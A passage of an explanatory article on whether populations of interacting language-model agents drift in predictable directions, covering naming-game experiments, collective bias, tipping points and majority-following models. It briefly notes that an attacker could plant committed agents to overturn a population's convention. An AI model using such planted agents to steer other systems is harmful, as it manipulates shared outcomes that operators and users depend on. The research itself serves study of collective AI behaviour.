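# Do Populations of Interacting AI Systems Drift in a Predictable Direction?

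## What directional drift means and how it can be measured

A population of interacting AI systems is a group of systems that read, copy, answer or compete with one another. Examples include language models that exchange messages and pricing programs that track each other's prices. The group's behaviour can change even if nobody alters any system, because each system reacts partly to the others' output. Researchers in physics, economics and computer science now study whether this change has a consistent direction and whether that direction can be predicted.

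In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026), copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o settled on a name for an object, with "Dog" and "Cat" as the only options. Some groups of 8 copies chose Dog and others chose Cat, but groups of 800 consistently chose Cat. Both group sizes used the same model, so testing a single copy would not have shown whether a group's choice was due to chance or a tendency.

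### Agents, populations and deployed populations

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, required an agent to work with little human oversight, break a broad objective into steps, act on its environment (for instance by writing to a computer) and cope with vague instructions and new tasks. Many systems in population experiments would not meet these criteria. For example, a copy of GPT-4o that can only answer "Dog" or "Cat" uses no tools and plans nothing. The study of populations therefore needs a broader definition, in which an agent is any program that responds to what others have done with a message or action of its own. A population is a set of agents that respond to one another, either directly or through something they all see, such as a news feed or a market price.

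A deployed population consists of AI systems in use outside an experiment, run by different operators. Researchers can't rerun it from the same starting state, as they can with an experimental population. Operators may also replace agents, rewrite their instructions or swap their underlying models while researchers are measuring the population. People usually take part too. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) add that models of mixed human and AI societies typically treat the artificial agents as independent, whereas real ones may act together because one company owns them or because they serve the same interest group.

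### Two meanings of "drift"

In ordinary speech, "drift" means slow movement in one direction, like a boat carried by a current. Population geneticists use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for changes in how common a gene variant is that are due to chance alone.

A jar of ten red and ten blue marbles illustrates drift in the genetic sense. Someone draws a marble at random, puts a new marble of the same colour into a second jar, returns the original, and repeats this until the second jar also holds 20. The second jar will contain exactly ten of each colour only about 18% of the time. If they fill a third jar from the second in the same way, then a fourth from the third, and so on, one colour will eventually disappear. It cannot return, because every new marble matches the colour of one in the previous jar.

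Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proved that the same arithmetic governs a simple model of text in which programs learn word frequencies from a shared body of writing and then write the next version of it. Let μ be a word's share of the text and M the number of words in the new version. If the new version replaces the old one entirely, then

expected next share = μ, variance of next share = μ(1 − μ)/M.

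The word's share changes randomly from one version to the next, but the average change is zero. If the word makes up a share μ of the text, the chance that it is missing from a new version of M words is (1 − μ)^M. For example, a word that makes up one thousandth of the text has a 37% chance of being missing from a new version of 1,000 words.

Neutral drift is change that comes from chance in sampling and copying and has no preferred direction. Tanaka calls it memetic drift when language models do the copying. Directional drift is a change in a population-level measurement that has the same sign across repeated runs, or across independent parts of the population. One possible cause is selection, in which agents copy or keep some variants more often than others.

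The two can occur together in the same jar. The chance that two random draws from the jar differ in colour is 2μ(1 − μ), and Riis's variance formula implies that this chance shrinks on average by a fraction 1/M each round. With 20 marbles that is 5% per round, so about half the variety is gone after 14 rounds. We can therefore predict that the jar will become uniform, and roughly how fast, but which colour survives is left to chance. Direction is a property of a particular measurement of a population, so a claim that "the population drifts" is incomplete unless it names the measurement.

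### Four questions

The important differences between cases of drift are whether the direction repeats across runs, whether anyone could have forecast it, whether the change continues or levels off, and what causes it.

Repetition across runs is the easiest to check. If two directions are equally likely, five runs will all go the same way one time in 16, and ten runs one time in 512. These odds assume that the runs are independent, but ten runs with the same model, wording and order of options may only show what happens in that one setup.

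A forecast must use only information available before the run, such as the responses of a single agent. Forecasting is a harder test than explaining the result afterwards, because almost any final state seems natural once you know it.

Early change is also weak evidence about the long run. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), 512 simulated users revised their AI assistants by imitating more successful users, with some random variation. The population ended up fluctuating around an attractor, a state that a system moves toward from many starting points, rather than moving in one direction indefinitely or freezing. Riis found that two kinds of text loop settle into different states. When the published text simply reflects what the programs write, it loses structure that is too deep for a short-memory program to reproduce. When publication rules reward quality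 or correctness, some of that structure survives.

Identifying the cause of drift is the hardest part, because a tendency inside the model, conformity among agents, selection and an outside event can all produce the same rising curve. Telling them apart usually takes an intervention. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) studied teams of language models that answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. As controls, some agents saw only their own earlier answer, and others saw answers to unrelated questions. On free-form mathematics problems, the two controls gave similar results. Bertalanič and Fortuna concluded that, in teams built from a single model, the gain usually credited to debate comes from answering a second time.

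### What to measure

An observable is a number computed from the whole population. A handful of them cover most of the research.

| Observable | Formula | Meaning of the symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Net opinion | m = (x₁ + … + x_N)/N | xᵢ is the opinion of agent i, from −1 to +1; N is the number of agents |
| Share holding a view | p = n/N | n is the number of agents with that view |
| Diversity | D = 1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²) | p₁ to p_K are the shares of K different views; D is the chance that two random draws differ |
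| Average position of texts | c = (e₁ + … + e_T)/T | eⱼ is a list of numbers that represents text j; T is the number of texts |
| Incident count | I = i₁ + … + i_N | iᵢ is the number of incidents involving agent i in a fixed period, with each incident assigned to one agent |
| Price level | P = w₁P₁ + … + w_GP_G | P₁ to P_G are the prices of G goods; the weights w add up to 1 |

Averaging opinions requires a numerical scale. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of the physics of opinion change, lists the usual choices: +1 and −1 for yes and no, −2 to +2 for five-point survey answers, and a continuous range from 0 to 1 or from −1 to +1 in theoretical work. An answer a on a survey scale from 0 to 10 converts to the −1 to +1 scale as (a − 5)/5. For a yes-or-no question, net opinion is 2p − 1, where p is the share answering yes.

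Computing the average position of texts requires an embedding, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The average of these lists can move in hundreds of dimensions, so even random movement will bring it closer to something. Testing for directional drift therefore requires an axis fixed in advance, such as the line from a set of polite texts to a set of hostile ones.

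Every observable omits some information. Net opinion is zero both when all agents are neutral and when they are split evenly between the two extremes, so Tanaka tracks the agents' spread around their average as well as the average itself. Incident counts rise when agents take more actions, so the number of incidents per action is often a better measure.

Some observables also show a pattern whatever the agents do. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) proposes running the simulation with a policy that has no behavioural content and rejecting any observable whose pattern still appears. He tried this on EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language models play households. Okun's law, which links unemployment to output, still appeared because the simulation's bookkeeping implied it. The Phillips curve, which links unemployment to inflation, did depend on how the households behaved.

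### From one agent to the whole

Forecasting an observable usually begins with coarse-graining, which means replacing the full description of every agent with a few numbers for the whole population. Weather forecasters do something similar when they track temperature instead of individual molecules. The simplification is exact if simulating every agent for one step and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then advancing the average with a simple rule.

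The simple rule often comes from a response function, the measured probability that one agent takes a particular action, given what it sees others do. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured one for agents that choose between two words and remember their last five encounters. They gave the language model each of the 1,365 possible memories and recorded the probability it assigned to each word. This let them simulate very large groups without calling the model again.

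A mean-field prediction replaces each agent's particular contacts with an average over the population. Suppose an agent that sees a share p of the others choosing A chooses A with probability f(p). If every agent sees the same share, the next share is about f(p). For example, if f(0.6) is 0.7, a share of 60% rises to about 70%. The share stops changing only where f(p) equals p.

Itkin argues that whether the shortcut works depends on what the agents look at. When all N agents react to the same population-wide number, the prediction error falls in proportion to 1/√N. When each community has its own feed, some error remains however many agents are added to the same communities. Curved responses also cause error. If each agent's response is the square of the signal it sees, and half the agents see 0.4 while half see 0.8, the average response is 0.40, but the response to the average signal is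 0.36. In tests where each agent had its own slightly wrong reading of the economy, Itkin calculated that the prediction for households' decisions to work would stop improving at about 29 agents, compared with about 25,000 for their decisions to spend, where the response was nearly a straight line.

The observable is compared with a null model, which describes what it would do if nothing pushed it in any direction. The choice of null can decide the result. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes this point about the common finding that AI models agree with each other too often. If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and their successes are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always succeed, and each model independently gets 60% of the rest right, expected agreement rises to 76%,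 although neither model influences the other. A researcher who ignored difficulty would mistake the extra eight percentage points for a sign of dependence.

### Why size alone does not make a population predictable

Large groups seem as if they should be easier to forecast, because individual quirks cancel out. They do cancel if the quirks are independent. Let each agent deviate from its expected behaviour with standard deviation s, and let r be the correlation between the deviations of any two agents. The variance of the sum then contains N terms of size s² and N(N − 1) terms of size rs². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

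s²[(1 − r)/N + r].

As N grows, (1 − r)/N approaches zero but r does not change. With 10,000 independent agents and s = 1, the standard deviation of the average is 0.01. With a correlation of 0.01 between agents, it is about 0.10, ten times as large, and increasing the number of agents to a million would barely reduce it. The average of the 10,000 correlated agents is only as precise as the average of 99 independent ones, and at this correlation, adding more agents could never make it more precise than the average of 100 independent ones.

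*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) splits each agent's error into a part that all agents share and a part of its own, and r is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. An obvious source of shared error is the base model, the trained model on which developers build their products. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for agents that read evidence with a common base model, and adding agents or varying their prompts cannot raise it. Shared base models are common in practice. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

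Mixing different base models helps less than one might hope, because they can make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters. Part of this correlation comes from defining error as the forecast minus the outcome. Under that definition, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge.

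The newer *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion with more controls. Small models estimated quantities to the nearest order of magnitude, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.83 across 105 pairs of models. Methods less sensitive to extreme items gave 0.64 to 0.67. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. The cause is unknown, since similar training text and peculiarities of the questions would both produce this pattern. Neither study measured how opinions or prices move over time, so its figure cannot simply be used as r in another setting, but both figures are far above the 0.01 that was enough to spoil the averaging.

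Interaction can raise the correlation further. On hard mathematics problems, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agreement within teams of agents running the same model rose from 0.51 to 0.78 on their correlation scale after the agents read each other's answers. On a difficult multiple-choice test, agreement started at about 0.97, and thirty debating agents produced no more variety in their answers than a single agent.

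Flint and colleagues found that, for one word pair, the chance of the same outcome rose from 0.599 with 3 agents to 1.00 with 1,000. This is compatible with the points above because the agents' shared tendency did not vary between runs. Each group used a single model with fixed responses, so only independent sampling noise was left to cancel out. Groups built on different models sometimes settled on opposite words. A shared tendency can therefore make a population look highly predictable in the laboratory and then reverse when an operator changes the model.

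### How long a trend takes to stand out

The simplest null model for change over time is a random walk, in which an observable moves up or down by a random amount at each step. Random walks often look like trends. After t steps with noise σ per step, the typical distance from the start is σ√t, while a real trend of μ per step moves the observable by μt. The trend's effect grows faster, but when μ is much smaller than σ, the effect of the noise is much larger at first.

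Suppose the trend is 0.01 per step and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per step. After 100 steps, the trend has contributed 1, and the standard deviation of the accumulated noise is also 1. After 400 steps, the trend has contributed 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so the trend reaches two standard deviations, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. Even then, a researcher has only an even chance of seeing a movement past the threshold, because noise is as likely to reduce the movement as to increase it. An 80% chance requires nearly 800 steps. Halving the trend quadruples the number of steps needed in both cases.

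The formula for correlated averages also gives a noise of 0.1 for 10,000 agents with a correlation of r = 0.01, if each agent's movement per step has a standard deviation of 1. If the agents were independent, the noise would be 0.01, and the same trend would reach two standard deviations after 4 steps instead of about 400.

This calculation suits quantities with no upper limit, such as the logarithm of a price. Net opinion runs from −1 to +1, so it cannot move by 4, and any steady trend in it must slow down or stop. A random walk is the wrong null model near an attractor, because the pull toward the attractor keeps the noise from accumulating.

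Researchers can detect drift with shorter runs if they repeat them. Four independent runs of 100 steps give as strong a test as one run of 400, as long as the trend is the same in each. A deployed population offers only one run, so researchers have to compare parts of it, such as separate local markets or separate communities on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The more these parts are subject to the same influences, the less independent evidence they provide. For example, a single update to a widely used model can affect all of them in the same week.

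## Agreeing on a word: when chance decides and when bias decides

In the naming game, agents must settle on a shared word without anyone choosing it for them. Researchers can repeat the game hundreds of times to test whether groups drift in the same direction. Whether chance or a bias in the underlying model determines the word depends largely on the size of the group.

### How the naming game works

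Researchers have used the naming game since the 1990s to study how conventions arise. In the classic version, each agent keeps a list of words for one object, and a speaker says a word from its list. If the listener knows the word, both delete every other word from their lists. If not, the listener adds it. When any agent can meet any other, the number of conversations needed for full agreement grows in proportion to N^(3/2), where N is the number of agents, according to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026). Quadrupling the number of agents therefore multiplies the number of conversations needed by eight.

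Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, adapted the game for language models. Each encounter has four steps:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, the available words in random order, and a record of its last five encounters, including both players' choices and the points earned.
3. Both agents choose a word at the same time.
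4. If the words match, each agent gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50. Both agents then add the encounter to their memory, and the oldest one drops out.

The model reads instructions for a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and answers which word Player 1 should pick. The instructions don't mention a group or changing partners, so agents have a reason to match their current partner but none to seek agreement across the group.

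### Groups of 24 agents

Ashery and colleagues used ten letters as the words and ran groups of 24 copies of a single model. They tested Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with each model the groups settled on one letter. They measured time in population rounds. Each round has as many encounters as there are agents, so an agent takes part in two per round on average. Groups of every model except Llama 2, the oldest, agreed within 15 rounds. Llama 3 groups also agreed with 200 agents and with all 26 letters.

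Some of the ten letters won far more often than others, which would not happen if the letters were interchangeable. Individual preferences explain part of this. A single Llama 3 agent with no memory usually picks A when it can choose from the whole alphabet, and groups of Llama 3 agents settle on A too. However, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 agents also favoured particular letters, even though the agents' first choices showed no detectable preference among the ten.

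With only two letters, Q and M, none of the four models showed a statistically significant preference in its first choice. Ashery and colleagues then ran 40 groups of each model:

| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

This is a collective bias, meaning that the group's preference differs from the one its members show alone. The evidence for it is very strong for the three Llama models. It is weak for Claude, whose split was 26 to 14, because a fair coin tossed 40 times gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The bias also depends on the words. Llama 3 groups always chose X over Y, but they chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs, which is consistent with chance.

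### How neutral agents produce a biased group

Ashery and colleagues followed Llama 3.1 agents through their first three choices to find where the bias comes from. On the second choice, an agent repeated its first word 99.4% of the time if that word had matched its partner's, and switched to its partner's word 97.3% of the time if it hadn't. Averaged across the four equally likely memories, the chance of choosing M was 48.7% on the second choice, which is not statistically different from even. It rose to 56.3% on the third.

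Much of the difference comes from agents that have failed to match twice. If a Llama 3.1 agent chose M while its partner chose Q, then switched to Q and met a partner who chose M, it picks M next 85% of the time. If the two letters are swapped throughout that history, an agent that treated them alike would pick Q 85% of the time, but Llama 3.1 picks Q only 45% of the time. As M becomes slightly more common, agents who choose it match more often and then keep choosing it.

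The group's preference comes from the model, but it appears only in response to particular memories. Neither an agent's first choice nor its choice after one encounter would reveal it, because after one encounter agents leaned slightly toward Q, the letter that eventually lost.

Training the model to follow instructions is at most part of the cause. Ashery and colleagues repeated the test on the version of Llama 3.1 without this training, using two random strings of characters as words. The chance of choosing one of them rose from 50.6% at the first choice to 63.0% at the second.

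### Agreement by chance alone

A group can also agree when its members have no bias at all. Tanaka built a model of this case called Quantized Simplex Gossip. Each agent has a belief, which is a list of probabilities for the K available labels. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker draws a label at random from its belief and says it to a randomly chosen listener, who then updates:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αy.

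Here x is the listener's old belief, x′ is its new one, and y is the message, with a 1 for the label the listener heard and a 0 for every other label. The adaptation rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one message moves the listener's belief.

Suppose every agent gives Dog and Cat a probability of 0.5 each. If speakers could transmit these probabilities directly, the agents' beliefs would never change. But a speaker has to say one word, and listeners treat that arbitrary choice as evidence. If the speaker says Dog and α is 0.2, the listener's probability for Dog rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. That listener will later say Dog 60% of the time, which pushes others toward Dog as well.

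This is neutral drift, as with the marbles drawn from one jar to fill another. The drift weakens as agents become more certain, because a speaker that is sure of a label always uses it.

Tanaka measures agreement by U, which equals 1 − D, where D is the diversity of the group's average belief. If agents' beliefs stay similar to one another, each interaction reduces D by an average fraction α²/(mN²), where m is the number of labels in a message. The squares arise because one message moves the group's average by an amount proportional to α/N, and random movements accumulate through their squares. Longer messages slow the process because several draws give a more accurate picture of the speaker's belief. Starting from equal probabilities, the number of interactions needed to reach an agreement level U* is approximately

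t ≈ (mN²/α²) ln[(1 − 1/K)/(1 − U*)].

For example, suppose there are two labels, each message carries one label, α = 0.2, and the target is U* = 0.9, which means one label has about 95% of the average belief. Eight agents need about 2,600 interactions to reach the target, and 16 agents need about 10,300. Doubling the group quadruples the number of interactions and doubles the number of population rounds.

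Tanaka tested these predictions on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, using groups of 2 to 32 agents, three made-up labels and no reward for matching. Early agreement grew at a rate close to the predicted 1/N², and the time to consensus rose roughly with N². Each group size had only five runs, and the timings exclude runs that ended without agreement. Tanaka estimated α by fitting it to the groups' behaviour, so the experiments support the predicted effect of group size but do not show that the speed can be predicted from a single agent's responses.

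### The crossover from chance to bias

Now suppose that speakers lean slightly toward one label. Tanaka represents this by multiplying a speaker's odds of saying the label by e^h. With h = 0.01, an agent with evenly divided beliefs says the favoured label 50.25% of the time. The chance that this label wins is then approximately

1/(1 + e^(−Γ)), with Γ = mNh/α.

Chance decides the winner when Γ is much less than 1, and bias decides it when Γ is much more than 1. With α = 0.2 and one label per message, the favoured label wins about 60% of the time in groups of 8, 73% in groups of 20, 98% in groups of 80, and practically always in groups of 800. A lean of a quarter of a percentage point is enough to decide the outcome, though reliably detecting it in a single agent would take well over 100,000 questions.

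Larger groups average out more of the sampling noise but not the shared bias, so bias matters more relative to chance. A higher adaptation rate, α, has the opposite effect, because the effect of bias grows in proportion to α while the noise grows with α².

Tanaka derives a similar quantity for speakers that exaggerate their own beliefs. These speakers raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, for instance, a speaker with a 60% belief in Dog says Dog 69% of the time. Exaggeration outweighs chance when

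(mN/α)|1/T − 1|

is well above 1 and T is below 1. (A figure caption in the paper has 2 in place of α, but the derivation gives α.) With α = 0.2, m = 1 and T = 0.99, the quantity is about 0.4 for 8 agents and 40 for 800, and it passes 1 at about 20 agents. Setting α = 1 and T = 0.95 gives almost the same numbers: 0.42, 42 and a crossover at 19 agents. However, the formula assumes that agents' beliefs change gradually. At α = 1, a listener becomes completely certain of the last label it heard, so there is nothing left to exaggerate and chance decides at every group size.

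Exaggeration strengthens whichever label is ahead, so it does not explain why the same label wins in every run. A consistent winner requires a difference between the labels, such as h. Tanaka's Dog-and-Cat runs with GPT-4o fit this account because only the large groups consistently chose the same label. To forecast the result, a researcher would have to measure h and α before running any groups.

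### Amplification, induction and reversal

Flint and colleagues tested how group size affects the game with rewards. They used four models (Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.1) and eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as {man, woman} and {old, young}. Their simulated agents drew words from each model's response function, the recorded probability of each word for every possible memory. Group sizes ranged from two to a million, according to Quadir's summary for City St George's, University of London.

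This shortcut is reliable only if the recorded probabilities match what the model does when it writes an answer. To check this for Phi-4, Flint and colleagues collected 1,000 written answers for each of 64 memories. The written answers differed significantly from the recorded probabilities for four memories, and chance alone would produce about three such differences.

In groups of 24, interaction changed individual preferences in three ways:

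- **Amplification:** agents already lean toward a word, and groups choose it even more often. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o groups did this with "Mexican" in the pair {American, Mexican}.
- **Induction:** agents have no initial preference, but groups favour one word. Both models' groups favoured "African" over "White" in this way.
- **Reversal:** groups favour the word that agents initially disfavour. Agents of both models leaned toward "straight" on their first choice, but their groups tended to settle on "gay".

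When each agent's bias is fixed, the classic naming game only amplifies it. Induction and reversal occur because a language model's bias depends on the contents of its memory.

For every model and word pair, larger groups favoured one word more consistently. Above some threshold size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold was 2 agents for Llama 3.1 with {short, tall} and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with {Black, White}. Size could also change the kind of bias. Llama 3.1 groups reversed the preference for "straight" only when they had at least six members.

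The general pattern matches Tanaka's crossover, but his formula does not fit the results exactly. GPT-4o groups chose "African" over "White" in 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10 and 98.1% with 100. If we set the bias in Tanaka's formula to match the 3-agent result, it predicts 79% for 10 agents and more than 99.99% for 100. The percentage rose more slowly with group size in the game with rewards, probably because agents keep a word that has just earned them points. A word that gains an early lead by chance can then spread through the group before the bias has much effect.

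The time to agreement also differs. Tanaka's neutral groups need a number of population rounds proportional to group size. In the simulations by Flint and colleagues, the typical number of rounds grew with the logarithm of group size. Going from 100 to 10,000 agents would therefore multiply the time by 100 in a neutral group, but only roughly double it in a group that rewards matching. Measuring agreement time at different group sizes is one way to tell whether agents are merely copying one another or actively reinforcing a common choice.

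The direction varied between models. With the pair {her, his}, groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his". Individual agents of all four models had almost identical initial preferences for this pair.

### Why a group can overrule its members

A simplified example shows how reversal and the effect of group size can have the same cause. Suppose agents with no memory choose word A 55% of the time, and A's share of choices grows only when it is above 60% and shrinks otherwise. A very large group starts at 55%, so A declines and B wins, even though every agent initially preferred A.

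In a small group, the first few choices can easily land on the other side of the boundary. If 8 agents each make one choice, A gets more than 60% of the choices 48% of the time. With 800 agents and the same starting preference and boundary, this happens only about 0.2% of the time, so only the small group has a realistic chance of settling on A.

The set of starting states that lead to a particular outcome is its basin of attraction. In the example, everything below 60% is in B's basin. The real groups are more complicated because the state of a group includes what every agent remembers. Flint and colleagues therefore tracked x_k, the share of agents with memory k, using a mean-field equation:

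dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j).

P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents whose memory stops being k, and the second counts agents whose memory becomes k. The group stops changing when the two terms are equal for every k.

Agreement on either word is one such resting state. To find out whether it lasts, Flint and colleagues calculated what happens after a small disturbance. For most models and word pairs, either only the usual winner was stable or both words were. Where only the usual winner was stable, a group that agreed on the other word would soon abandon it. Where both were stable, the usual winner won because groups with empty memories started in its basin of attraction.

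*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that large populations starting from the same conditions never reach the other stable convention. But they could keep that convention if something else established it, such as instructions from an operator or memories copied from an older group. The usual direction of change therefore depends on the starting point as well as the model.

Change normally stops once everyone agrees, because agents that remember only one word keep repeating it. Llama 3.1 was an exception for two word pairs. With {less, more}, agreement on either word was unstable, so large groups kept using both.

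### Overturning an established word

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly groups hold on to a convention. They started with groups whose members all agreed on one letter, then added committed agents, which always chose the other letter. If there were enough committed agents, the rest of the group switched.

The number of committed agents needed to overturn an agreement varied greatly. For Llama 3, one committed agent in a group of 48 (2%) could overturn agreement on Q, but overturning M took six. Llama 2 groups of 24 gave up M only when 16 members (67%) were committed to Q. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups needed five committed agents out of 24 to switch in either direction, which fits the model's weak preference between the two letters. Ashery and colleagues cite human experiments that found a tipping point at about 25%.

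Later results from more models are just as varied. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), groups running two of the models switched conventions when 20% of agents were committed, while groups running five others needed at least 30%. With two more models, groups kept their convention at every percentage tested, and with another two they never formed one.

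So a small committed minority can reverse the direction a group would otherwise take. In a deployed population, an attacker could have planted the committed agents, or they could be ordinary products whose operators have fixed one of their settings.

### When agents meet only their neighbours

In all the experiments described so far, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) took the recorded probabilities for the same four models and eleven word pairs and placed up to 100,000 agents on networks. In the sparsest network, each agent interacted only with its four neighbours.

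Of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, 42 reached agreement on every network, and in 40 of these the same word usually won regardless of the network. In the other two, GPT-4o with {he, she} and with {tall, short}, the usual winner changed with the network. When any agent could meet any other, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with larger groups. When each agent had four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and 100% with 100,000.

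For {she, he}, increasing the group size made the outcome more predictable both when everyone could meet everyone and when the network was sparse, but the two settings favored opposite words. A forecast that assumed everyone could meet everyone would have been completely wrong for the largest sparse network. Such reversals were rare, but a researcher who did not know the network could not have predicted one from an individual agent's responses to the two words.

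Networks can also make agreement possible. Llama 3.1 groups of 1,000 or more never agreed on a word from the pair {young, old} when any agent could meet any other, but they always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. They no longer agreed when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every interaction, so the agreement depends on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly.

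The position of committed agents also matters. In a network of 10,000 agents with a few highly connected hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 35% when they had the fewest connections, 16% when they were placed at random, and 3% when they occupied the hubs.

### How far the results carry over

A weak bias shared by all agents becomes more decisive as the group grows. This finding is the most likely to apply elsewhere, but it depends on agents responding to each other in pairs and on the group being able to agree. Agents that instead follow the majority of the whole group can behave differently, and may lose the ability to agree above a critical group size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested such agents using newer models, including GPT-5 mini, and found that the measured bias tended to fall as groups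 grew from 20 to 500 agents.

The direction is harder to generalize, because researchers can forecast it before running a group only if they know how the model responds to every memory that matters and who meets whom. Recording every response is easy with two words, but ten words and five remembered encounters produce about ten billion possible memories. Researchers would then have to sample the most common memories, and finding those requires running at least some groups.

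Real agents also exchange more than single words. When Flint and colleagues had agents give short reasons for their choices, neutral agents still produced biased groups, and the bias still grew with group size. The team did not establish whether reversal occurs in this version too. Matching words is a simple task. It has no right answer, unlike a mathematics problem, and no opposing arguments to weigh, unlike a political discussion. The bias in these games is a mismatch between agents and their group, and does not by itself mean that the group has moved away from human values.

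Every group in these experiments consisted of copies of one model. GPT-4o groups settle on "his" and Phi-4 groups on "her". A group mixing the two might settle on the word preferred by the more numerous model or by the model less likely to switch, or it might fail to agree. The models are also old by late-2026 standards. Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 were all released within about a year of one another, yet their groups did not all settle on the same word from {her, his}, so there is little reason to expect their successors to share a direction.

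## Following the majority: predicting a group from one agent's responses

In the naming game, each agent knows only about its own recent partners. On a message board or a ranked feed, an agent may instead see what everyone has chosen. Such a group is easier to analyse because a single number, the net opinion, summarises almost everything each agent reacts to.

### A choice with no right answer

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, had language models choose between two meaningless options. They first posted the study in 2024, and *Science Advances* published it in 2026. It covers ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, in groups of up to 1,000 copies of one model. Half the agents start with each option, and a program then repeats three steps:

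1. It picks one agent at random.
2. It shows this agent a list of all the others, under random names, with the option each one supports.
3. It asks the agent which option it wants to support, and the answer becomes the agent's new opinion.

The agent has no memory and does not see its own earlier opinion. The prompt refers to the other agents as "friends", but it contains no instruction to agree and no offer of a reward. One round has as many updates as there are agents.

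With 50 agents and ten rounds, groups of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs. Groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B groups moved clearly toward agreement but did not reach it within the ten rounds.

De Marzo and colleagues named the two options k and z instead of "yes" and "no" because the models were strongly biased toward "yes". Single letters still produced a slight bias, so the program kept swapping the two names at random, which left neither option with an advantage.

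### From one agent's response to the group's resting states

De Marzo and colleagues then measured how often a single agent chooses the first option at each value of the net opinion m. For nine of the ten models, the result was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(bm) + 1].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through zero. The number b measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. At b = 0 the agent picks either option with equal probability, and at a very large b it joins even the smallest majority. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the curve, because it leaned slightly against small majorities.

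This formula is enough to predict the group. An agent that has just updated holds opinion +1 with probability P and −1 with probability 1 − P, so its expected opinion is 2P − 1, which equals tanh(bm). The opinion it gave up was m on average. One update therefore changes the net opinion by (tanh(bm) − m)/N on average, and a round of N updates gives

dm/dt = tanh(bm) − m.

The group stops changing when m = tanh(bm). An even split, m = 0, always satisfies this condition. The value of b, which is the slope of tanh(bm) at m = 0, determines whether there are other solutions.

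Suppose 60% of agents support the first option, so m = 0.2. With b = 0.8, an agent that sees this split picks the first option only 58% of the time, so the majority shrinks. The same happens to every other majority, and the group settles at an even split (m = 0). With b = 1.5, the agent picks the first option 65% of the time, so the majority grows until m is about +0.86, where 93% of agents are on one side. If the second option leads at the start, the group ends near −0.86 instead. An even split is still an equilibrium at b = 1.5, but it is unstable, so a small lead for either option grows. The change between these two behaviours happens at b = 1.

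Physicists use the same equation for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others. The match between formula and simulation is fairly unsurprising, because these agents have no memory and receive only the list as input, so the response curve contains everything that determines the group's behaviour. The more important finding is that one curve with one adjustable number fits such different models.

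### Agreement is predictable, but its side is not

Near an even split, tanh(bm) is nearly bm, so a small lead grows by a factor of e^(b − 1) per round. With b = 1.5, it doubles about every 1.4 rounds. In a group of N agents that starts exactly balanced, the first lead arises by chance and is typically about 1/√N. It takes roughly ln(√N)/(b − 1) rounds to become large, which is 4 rounds for 50 agents and only 7 for 1,000.

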